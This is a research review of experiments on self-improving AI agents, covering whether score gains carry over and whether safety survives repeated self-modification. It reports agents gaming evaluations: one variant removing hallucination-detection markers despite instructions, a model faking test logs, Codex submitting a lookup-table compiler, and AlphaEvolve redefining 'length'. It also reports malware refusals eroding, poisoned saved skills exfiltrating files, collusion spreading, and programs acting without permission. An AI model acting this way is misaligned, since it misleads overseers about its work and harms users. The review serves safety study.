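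*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) probably has the closest design. It let agents revise their own instructions, memory or tools during ordinary assistant work, then gave them and unchanged copies the same safety tests. The changed agents completed more tasks in almost every comparison, but they also had safety failures that the copies did not. This shows that task completion can rise while safety falls, but not how often this happens, because Das and colleagues deliberately searched for tasks on which the changed agent would fail and the copy would not. Their agents also kept changes in response to feedback, without competing against other variants on a benchmark.

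Some of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's already holds the code, parent and benchmark score of every working variant, so researchers could test those variants for safety.

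## Experiments on self-rewriting agents: do higher scores mean better work?

Whether a higher-scoring variant does better work is easier to test than whether it is safe, and can be tested first. The test requires a second measurement that played no part in the search. If both scores rise, the agent has probably improved, but if only the benchmark score rises, the loop has raised the score without improving the agent's work. Several groups have made such measurements, with very different results.

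### Gains that carried over

The Darwin Gödel Machine did well when tested on a benchmark that had not guided its search. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent it had found using SWE-bench and ran it on Polyglot. The agent solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. Selecting on Polyglot directly had produced an agent that solved 30.7%, so the SWE-bench agent achieved almost nine-tenths of that agent's gain over the first.

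The reverse transfer was much weaker. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent and 50.0% for the agent selected on SWE-bench. On 200 tasks, the usual number in these comparisons, its lead over the first agent is nine tasks, which could be luck. A Polyglot exercise mostly requires a new solution in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may require changes in several files of a large project, so it is not very surprising that skills carry over better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the other way.

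Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model inside the agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%, a larger gain than with the model used in the search. With o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. In another test, a version of the loop given only Python tasks produced an agent that also did well in other programming languages.

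The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system of the same type, gave similar results. Wang and colleagues ran it on all 500 tasks of the SWE-bench version they used, and its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that did not overlap with these, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. In percentage points, the gain on the new tasks was about two-thirds of the gain on the tasks used for selection.

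These tests make it unlikely that the agents had merely memorised answers or adapted to the quirks of one set of tasks. They are weaker evidence against shortcuts that work across benchmarks. SWE-bench and Polyglot both run tests on an agent's code, so a trick for passing tests without solving the problem could raise both scores.

### The hallucination experiment

*Darwin Gödel Machine* also documents a case in which a higher score did not mean better work. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model inside the agents, tended to write text that looked like a tool call and its result instead of calling the tool. In one example, it wrote a log of six passing tests with a running time of 0.001 seconds and explained what each test had verified, although no test had run. According to Sakana AI, such logs became part of the agent's later input, so the agent treated its changes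 as tested.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this fault with the same loop, replacing the coding score with a score for not inventing tool use. The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's plain text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations and, only if it had none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, with a maximum of 2. Three tasks are very few, but Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an agent that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on others.

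The run lasted 150 iterations. The second-best variant, number 96, scored 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting claimed results from the model's text when no tool had run. Variant 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It did so by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could not detect invented test results, and the model could go on producing them.

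Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents because agents cheated more often when they could read it. Hiding it was not enough here, since the agents could still edit the markers the detector relied on.

The researchers noticed because the archive records every change, so they could read variant 114's edit. It replaced three marker entries with a single tidier record, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". Anyone who knew the purpose of the markers would have seen the problem, but a hurried reviewer might have taken the edit for routine cleanup. The edit doesn't show whether the model had worked out what the markers were for. Zhang and colleagues describe only this variant in detail. Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases" but gives no number, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

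The case matters for safety because an agent that reports tests it never ran is untrustworthy, and the new score was a reasonable attempt to detect that. Once the loop selected for the score, a variant that still had the fault got the highest one. An operator who adds a safety score to an acceptance test should expect selection to put the same pressure on that score.

### How often a measured gain disappears in use

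Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, has tried to measure how common such failures are. Its first study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026; reprinted in Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, *SpecBench*, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. In each run, an agent spent 100 steps optimising a piece of code. The agents rewrote other programs rather than themselves, but the loop had the same form.

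The researchers used 43 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out one operation, such as a normalisation, on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast that model trained. They counted reward hacking whenever the kernel ran faster in isolation but training was no faster or failed. They also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, which covers tasks such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the researchers judged it by its score on the full set.

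On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score without any real gain, as did 46.8% on ALE-Bench. Without countermeasures, the KernelBench rate ranged across models from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of search and by 57.8 points after 100.

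These numbers are striking, but they rest on a broad definition of reward hacking. Suppose an operation takes 1% of the training time and an agent genuinely makes it twice as fast. Training then speeds up by only about 0.5%, so a small timing error could get the change counted as reward hacking. Other cases are clearly worse, such as a kernel that switches off the gradients a model needs for training, or one that works only for a narrow range of input sizes. The 73.8% is best read as the share of optimisations whose measured gain disappeared in realistic use, for whatever reason. An operator has reason to worry about all of them, because a loop that selects on the visible score would keep them.

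The study also tried a simple remedy, having the model review its own search for signs of reward hacking. When the review followed every new best score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviews at random steps helped on KernelBench when each step had a 15% chance of a review, but not when the chance was 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason for this, so part of the benefit may be noise.

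### SpecBench and the compiler that was a lookup table

For SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues wrote 30 larger tasks, ranging from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks one feature at a time. The second set is a held-out test that combines the features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification already demands such combinations, so a program that really meets it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as

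gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The study covered about 2,000 experiments with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Every model could pass almost all of the visible tests, so the visible scores were almost useless for telling which programs were good. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points among tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

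The most extreme case that Zhao and colleagues describe comes from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

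Such blatant exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had built parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows could not handle columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues also call this reward hacking, and it fits the usual definition because the score overstates what the program can do, but it isn't cheating in the ordinary sense. The gap therefore reflects both cheating and ordinary lack of skill, which probably explains much of why weaker models had larger gaps.

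More visible tests did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap in one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap in the compiler task grew by 25 points. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points, so its improvement amounts to about three tests. More search didn't reliably help either, because the extra steps gave the agents more chances both to repair their programs and to find something that merely scored well.

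A compiler from outside the benchmark is in some ways more instructive than the lookup table. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, and it passed a respected suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite contained only valid programs, so development had never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. No one had cheated, and the compiler did its main job well, but it lacked a safeguard that the score did not cover. The same failure is a concern for an agent selected only for solving tasks.

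### What users of AlphaEvolve saw

In these experiments, researchers set the tasks and knew what to look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems, running more than 2,300 experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to score well on an evaluation function the user supplies.

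Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but if that function measures a list's length, a program can score well by changing what counts as length. Another user said that when they thought a run was going well, often "it was cheating".

Bäuerle and colleagues added an agent that checks each experiment for known loopholes before it starts. The agent caught many common ones, but new ones still emerged during the runs. The users dealt with these by looking at pictures of the results, stopping suspicious runs, rewriting the evaluation and starting again. This worked well enough for the users to find new results and publish several papers.

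The study is based on interviews and logs, and it doesn't give a rate of reward hacking. It shows how much of the success depended on people who understood the problem well enough to tell a real solution from a fake one. They also repaired the score whenever it failed, and an unattended self-improvement loop would have no one to do that.

### AIDE²: less reward hacking after selection on private grades

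Weco AI published a contrary result in September 2026. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another. The agent being rewritten works on tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm, and sees a public score as it works. When it has used up a fixed budget, it submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. The average private grade determines whether the new version replaces the current one.

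The main run took eight days and accepted seven of the 99 rewrites it tried. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the first and final agents on benchmarks that had not influenced the run.

| | First agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
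| MLE-Bench (average percentile) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Reward hacking on kernel tasks (lower is better) | 55% | 32% | 39% |

In this experiment, higher scores meant better work. The final agent clearly outscores the first agent on every benchmark except WeatherBench 2, where the first agent's three runs varied widely. Its lead over the engineers' agent is within the margin of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench.

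The drop in reward hacking in the last row is surprising because the loop had never used kernel tasks or measured reward hacking. The agent was selected for scoring well, yet it had become less prone to score gains that disappear in use.

The most plausible explanation is that the agent used the public score, while the loop selected on a private grade. If an agent hands in solutions that exploit the public score, its private grade falls and the loop rejects it. An agent that returned the lookup-table compiler from SpecBench would have received a grade of zero. The rejected rewrites support this explanation. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score could have accepted them. Some may have scored well by luck rather than by exploiting the score, but a private grade helps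 against both.

On this explanation, the fall in reward hacking is less of a bonus than it first appears, because the loop may have improved something close to what it was selecting for. The private grade rewards solutions that still work on data the agent has not seen, and the kernel test similarly measures whether a faster kernel is still faster inside a real model. The result is encouraging for the use of private grades, but it gives little reason to expect improvement in qualities further from the grade, such as staying within permissions.

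The evidence for the fall is also weak. The percentages come from 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and a model it had to work in, so the first agent's 55% is 21 pairs and the final agent's 32% is 12. If the pairs were independent, the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 45 percentage points. They are probably not fully independent, because the same kernel can appear with more than one model. The final agent and the engineers' agent differ by only three pairs. All the evolved agents compared come from one lineage, so another run might have turned out differently.

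The rate can also fall because an agent gets worse at speeding up kernels. A pair counts as reward hacking only if the kernel is more than 2% faster in isolation and then either loses more than half of that speedup in training or crashes there. An agent that never made a kernel faster would have a rate of zero. A fall from 21 pairs to 12 could mean nine more kernels that kept at least half of their speedup in training, nine more that never passed the 2% threshold, or a mixture. Weco AI's first study defined reward hacking differently, so the 55% and the earlier 73.8% are not comparable.

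Srikanth and colleagues do not know which of the rewrites caused the change. One candidate is a sentence that the final agent adds to every request for code, reminding the model that a private test will score the solution and that it should prefer robust approaches. If that sentence is responsible, the improvement might disappear as soon as a later rewrite drops it. The final agent also has a rule against picking solutions with suspiciously high scores, but a replay of the held-out runs showed that the rule never changed the agent's choice. Better search and shorter prompts may also have helped, since stronger agents had smaller gaps on SpecBench.

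One accepted change shows a limit of the private grade. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, and the repair seems sensible. But the agent's code could therefore change how the private scoring worked. The same access would have allowed a patch that made the scoring more lenient, and the higher grade would have made that patch more likely to be kept. The agent that rewrites the code also reads the private grades of earlier versions, so the private grade is still a target even though the agent doing the tasks never sees it.

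### Does a high scorer make a good parent?

Choosing parents by their scores assumes that a good coder will also be good at improving coders. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by running their Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). After each run, they found the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then calculated how well the number each system uses to choose parents had predicted that best score.

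| What the system uses to choose parents | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| The agent's own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Results of the agent and its descendants (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

(These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results.)

Squaring the correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's coding score. The benchmark was therefore a poor predictor even of later scores on the same benchmark.

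The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimate = tasks solved by the whole family / tasks attempted by the whole family

Suppose agent A solves 3 of 10 tasks, and its two children solve 12 of 20 and 9 of 20. Agent B solves 5 of 10, and its only child solves 4 of 20. By their own scores, B is the better parent, with 50% against 30%. By the family estimate, A is better, with 24 of 50 (48%) against 9 of 30 (30%). (To calculate the correlations fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant.)

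Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. A family's results include many more tasks than an agent's own score. A score from a few tasks is a noisy measure of skill, and noise alone weakens a correlation. Each system also built its own family tree, so the three rows describe different agents. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 for the family estimate against 0.406 and 0.444 for the agents' own scores. On Polyglot the advantage grows, with 0.873 against 0.357 and 0.274.

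The Huxley-Gödel Machine's main practical advantage was speed. Starting from 40%, it reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time. Its family estimate becomes informative only once an agent has descendants, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to judge a change before building on it.

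Srikanth and colleagues tried a more direct test with AIDE². They took the best agent from the first half of their run, which had matched or beaten the engineers' agent on all four outside benchmarks, and had it write the rewrites. Over three runs of 50 steps, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent in the same role. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to be conclusive. So far, there is no clear sign that the better research agent was also better at improving research agents.

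Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that outside coding, there is less reason to expect a link between an agent's skill at a task and its skill at modifying itself. For example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry need not get better at changing its own code. They therefore built agents with one part that does the task and another that writes the modifications, and let the agents rewrite both. On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, it did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems, which struggled unless someone had customised them for the field.

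The clearest evidence that skill at a task and skill at modifying agents can vary separately is a transfer test. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used them to produce agents for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The transferred agents did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that writes modifications. The part that had learned to review papers and design rewards contributed very little. Unlike the correlations for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, this test does not measure how strongly the two skills are linked, and the experiments used fixed tasks and unchanging language models. Still, it shows that the task score directly tests only one part of such an agent, so the part that writes the next version could become worse, or less careful, while the score stays the same.

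## Experiments on repeated improvement: does safety last?

Several groups have tested agents' safety before and after the agents changed themselves. In most of these experiments, the agents did better on their tasks but worse on at least one safety test. The size of the decline depends heavily on the language model and on what the agent is allowed to change.

### Better coders that refuse less

*Your Agent May Misevolve*, the broadest of these studies, covers four things a self-improving agent can change: its model's parameters, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the steps in which it calls the model and combines the answers). The researchers gave existing self-improvement systems safety tests that had played no part in the improvement.

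SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and built up a memory of strategies that had helped. The model's parameters did not change. The researchers then asked the agent to write 160 pieces of malicious software, such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the memory and 54.4% with it, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Over the same three rounds, its SWE-bench score rose from 46% to 60%, or from 23 tasks to 30.

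| What changed | System | Task performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-bench subset: 46% to 60% | Malware requests refused: 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Model parameters | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Coding problems: 19.9% to 31.7% | Malware requests refused: 31.3% to 0.6% |
| Model parameters | SEAgent, which operates a desktop computer | Tasks in a code editor: 13.0% to 40.5% | Risky test tasks completed unsafely: 39.5% to 55.3% |
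| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Coding problems: 81.6% to 93.3% | Malware requests refused: 36.3% to 5.6% |

(The task results for the two systems that change model parameters come from those systems' own papers.)

In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. After this training, its share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Harmful training data did not cause the decline, as the researchers found nothing unsafe in the problems or the solutions. When they instead trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, the share fell to 52.25%. They suspect that the pressure to optimise for task performance caused the decline, but the comparison shows only that it does not depend on one training method.

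SEAgent shows how the inability argument can fail. In one test, a user asked the agent to put a question to an AI assistant on what was really a phishing page. Before its self-training, the agent clicked on the text box and got no further, so the phishing failed. After training, it could complete the task but was no more cautious, and it clicked the buttons that led to the malicious page.

AFlow is the closest to the loops in which benchmark scores determine which changes are kept. Over 20 rounds, it searched for the workflow with the best score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The winning workflow generates three answers and picks one, much like a change that the Darwin Gödel Machine made to itself. A reviewer would probably approve it. But if the model refuses a malware request 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts will all be refusals only about 4.8% of the time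 (0.363³). A selection step that tends to pick answers containing code would therefore remove most refusals, and the workflow's measured refusal rate was 5.6%. In one case, the step chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

To test tools, the study gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where security mattered. One such tool unpacked archives without checking the file paths inside them, so a malicious archive could place files outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. This test did not compare agents before and after improvement. It also had no group of agents that wrote fresh code each time, so the result mostly measures how often the models write insecure code.

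### Controls and partial fixes

The SE-Agent experiment does not show that the strategies themselves were harmful, because other parts of the prompt changed too. Before the improvement, the agent's general instructions were one sentence calling it a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, they also told it to learn from earlier successful software tasks, and the notes came before the malware request. Some of the fall in refusals may therefore come from a long prompt that presents the request as one more programming job. Unrelated notes of the same length would have been a useful control. Operators have reason to worry either way, since the agent needs some such prompt to use its memory.

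Another memory experiment had a clearer control. The researchers gave seven models invented records of past customer interactions in which a bad action had often earned high ratings, such as giving a refund to someone who had only asked about the exchange policy. Without the records, no model gave an unsafe answer. With them, unsafe answers in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result shows that a misleading memory can corrupt an agent's judgment, but it doesn't measure how often agents acquire one, because the researchers wrote the records.

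They also let one agent build its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations. The agent seemed stable until about the 60th, when its behaviour suddenly got worse, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A safety test after 50 conversations would have given no warning.

The fixes helped only partly. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% without lowering its SWE-bench score. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's selection step raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%, still far below the original 36.3%. For one Absolute-Zero model, extra safety training restored less than three-quarters of the safety it had lost. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and some refused few malware requests even at the start, so the study's percentages are a poor guide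 to current systems.

### Saved skills that carry harm forward

An agent that learns from its users can also learn from malicious ones. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save successful procedures as "skills", files of instructions for later use. In their example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends private local configuration files to an outside server, and asks it to save the script as the standard convention. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks for the standard scripts for a fresh copy of a project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the files to the server.

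Mao and colleagues' benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, contains 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Groups of three malicious tasks alternate with groups of three harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after each group. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session that carries over only the saved skills. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, and a method for writing skills, all with the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7.

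Every combination saved unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 combinations loaded at least one of these skills and 15 did harm. In 12 of those 15, the agent also completed more of its work than an agent without saved skills, so an operator who watched only task performance would have seen an improvement.

The study's control suggests that the agents became unsafe mainly because of the malicious requests. When the researchers replaced these with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The title suggests more broadly that practice itself makes agents unsafe. The result is a serious concern for an operator whose agent learns from strangers' requests, but it is less relevant to a loop that practises only on a trusted benchmark.

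One method, SkillOpt, did well on both counts. The main judge model detected no harm by agents using it in the new session. A second judge detected harm in about 1% of the tasks with Claude Code, where SkillOpt also raised the share of completed work from 26.7% to 45.3%. With another agent, SkillOpt wrote some very general unsafe skills, but no later task loaded them, so luck may partly explain why no harm was detected there.

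Mao and colleagues also built a filter called SafeEvolve, which cuts risky passages from new skills and retires skills that later lead to harm. With two of the skill-writing methods on one agent, it reduced the harm rate in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the completion rate also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to better preserve useful steps had a harm rate of 5.3% and a completion rate of 52.0%.

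The researchers also ran the filter using only information about usefulness. Harm still fell to 8.0%, and completed work rose to 72.0%. Removing skills that did not help apparently removed many harmful ones too. So selecting for performance can improve safety, although in this case it left twice as much harm as the full filter did.

### Habits that experience teaches

Agents can also drift without being attacked, because they learn from what is rewarded. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave models mathematics problems and a choice between using a coding tool, which lost them 0.7 points, and reasoning without it, which lost them 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raises the expected score on a hard problem if it increases the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, compared with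 about 42 on an easy problem.

Skipping the tool on easy problems was thus usually sensible, but the models carried the habit over to hard ones. Qwen3-4B, a small model with extra training in using the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems at first, but on only 17.2% after its prompt included a record of five easy problems. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, while its performance on easy ones hardly changed. A benchmark of easy tasks can therefore miss the decline of a habit that matters elsewhere, although the loss here was of skill more than of safety.

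In another experiment, eight agents could see one another's choices in a game where collusion was rewarded only if enough of them took part. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds, even among models that Han and colleagues had trained against it. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents and collusion often died out, so experience strengthened the trained behaviour instead of weakening it.

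Han and colleagues conclude that current alignment training offers limited protection, but one of their results is more encouraging. In a bargaining game, agents had to keep pushing a price in the direction assigned to them. A model trained to do this kept violations low through all six rounds, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini broke their assigned roles more and more often. These were small or older models in artificial games, so neither result is strong evidence of how well the training of current models would last.

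### A permission check that went out of date

An agent can also become unsafe when its environment changes, even if its code does not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that may act only when they have permission. (This is a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) In each round, a language model edits a program so that it uses fewer resources or is easier to maintain, and tests determine which variants are acceptable. A separate record shows what each program did. A program cannot pass by refusing everything, because it must also complete the work it is permitted to do.

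The first program runs a full permission check before every action. In one set of tasks, a full check takes 12 units, while checking whether the permission's version number has changed takes 1. An obvious improvement is to store the result and repeat the full check only when the number changes. For 100 identical requests under an unchanged permission, this reduces the total for checking from 1,200 units to 111. The improved program passes all the initial tests.

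Then the service introduces delegated permission, in which one person's permission depends on another's. If someone revokes the permission it depends on, the delegated permission also becomes invalid, but its version number stays the same, so the improved program keeps acting on its stored answer. The first program still behaves correctly because it runs the full check every time.

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 improvement histories and introduced this rule or a similar one after four rounds. The first program remained correct in all 72. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved, 22 took unauthorised actions. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The initial tests could not have caught the problem, because the kind of revocation that caused it did not exist yet.

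### Two ways to keep an unsafe program running

Once the researchers added tests for the new rule, editing the current program soon repaired the fault, but loops that chose programs from an archive by their old scores kept running the unsafe ones. To test whether this also happens in existing search software, Zhang and colleagues used parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs, and three functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran 48 histories and introduced a new rule after eight rounds.

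After 100 rounds, selection by stored scores still chose an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 histories, although every affected archive contained a correct one. In one case, an unsafe program from round 3 was selected over correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 because its stored score of 0.108 had not been updated. It would have scored zero on the new tests.

Refreshing the scores by running every stored program on the current tests cut unsafe selections from 22 to zero on the study's main tests, and from 25 to 3 on independent tests that combined events in new ways. One of those three selected programs saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all requests. Checking one request updated that number, which made an outdated decision on another request look current.

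The effect of retesting depends on which program the loop retests. In the earlier set of 72 histories, retesting only the parent, the program that the model would edit next, left all 22 unsafe programs in use. When the loop instead retested the program that would run, it replaced all 22 with safe ones.

The other mechanism needs no change in the rules. Many loops keep the current program whenever no variant passes the acceptance test, which is a sensible default only if the current program is acceptable. If it also fails the test, the loop keeps running it despite having detected the fault.

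Zhang and colleagues tested this with 42 programs that had already failed, asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each for two repairs per program. In 14 of the 84 cases, both repairs failed. Keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running in all 14, while returning to the first program restored safety every time. In a longer experiment, an unsafe program remained in use in 346 rounds after full testing had begun. Each time, the tests had rejected the incumbent and both variants, and the loop had run the incumbent again. All but one of the 346 came from runs where Qwen3 Coder made the edits.

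### Retest, roll back or pause

Because of these mechanisms, a loop should test a program under current conditions before running it. If the program fails, the loop should roll back to an earlier version that passes now, or pause until the model produces one if there is none. A past pass is not enough, because in 20 of the 72 histories, the most recent program to have passed the complete old tests was unsafe under the new rule.

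In the one experiment that required pausing, a new rule made every stored program, including the first, invalid in 24 histories. The model found a correct replacement in the first round of repair in 23 of them and in the second round in the other, so only one history had to pause, for one round.

The program that runs need not be the one the model edits next. Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder had written the 42 failed programs. After six rounds of repair, they left 14 unsafe when they kept editing the current version, but only one when they edited the original instead. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs either way, but they sometimes needed more than one round, and a safe fallback would have protected users in the meantime.

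Zhang and colleagues ran 288 histories of 12 rounds each to find out what is lost by keeping a system safe. The histories covered user sessions, file access, tool approval and user consent.

| Rule | Fully correct programs at the end, of 288 | Average saving in running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent and keep it if all variants fail | 193 | 60.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as the program runs | 253 | 47.9% |
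| Roll back to a version that passes now | 288 | 43.5% |
| Run all tests from the first round | 288 | 43.4% |

Full testing and validated rollback therefore kept savings above 43% without losing correctness. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which is more than the improvements save if each version handles only one batch of work. At 100 batches per version, full testing brought the total cost, including tests, to about 37% below the first program's, and rollback brought it to about 35% below.

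Much of the extra saving in the first row came from skipping checks that were still needed. In the consent tasks, where a program must have a user's valid agreement before acting, the average saving reached 70.6% in the third round, when only 15.3% of the programs were safe. Programs in this group went from safe to unsafe 61 times, and in 60 of those cases the running cost fell at the same time, so an operator who watched only the cost would have mistaken them for improvements.

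### Did selecting for the score cause the failures?

The study also includes a small version of a control that research on benchmark scores needs. In 36 runs on the consent tasks, the loop picked the cheapest of the programs that passed its tests. In 36 matched runs, it ignored cost and chose among the passing programs essentially at random. Unsafe programs were in use in 149 of 432 rounds when the loop selected by cost and in 141 of 432 when it did not. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in final safety.

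In these runs, most of the danger came from the edits themselves rather than from picking the cheapest result. Asking the model for clearer code instead of lower costs did not remove the danger either, and Qwen3 Coder produced persistent failures under both instructions. The comparison is too small to rule out a moderate effect of selection, and both groups had to pass the same tests. Each round also had only two new variants, far fewer than in the searches where selection should do the most damage.

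The choice of model made a much larger difference. In a related set of 66 runs with unchanging rules, GPT-5.6 Sol had no unsafe program in use in any of 792 rounds, and in the best conditions it saved more than 75% of running costs. Together with the fall in reward hacking in AIDE², this shows that repeated improvement does not have to make an agent less safe. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model whose programs failed in 22 of 24 cases when the rules changed, so its perfect record under the old rules was not evidence of how its programs would perform under new ones.

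Safety also held in a more realistic setting, though the agents improved too little for this to be a strong test. Zhang and colleagues let models revise the workflow of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, then tested the agents on conversations in which the customer had withdrawn consent. The agents proposed an unauthorised action in 63 of 672 cases before the revisions and in 57 of 672 after six rounds. Their success at ordinary tasks did not clearly rise.

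### Small programs, written rules and fixed editors

Zhang and colleagues could measure safety exactly, because a written rule determined whether each action was allowed. A general coding agent has no such complete set of rules. Retesting and rollback protect only against failures that someone has written a test for.

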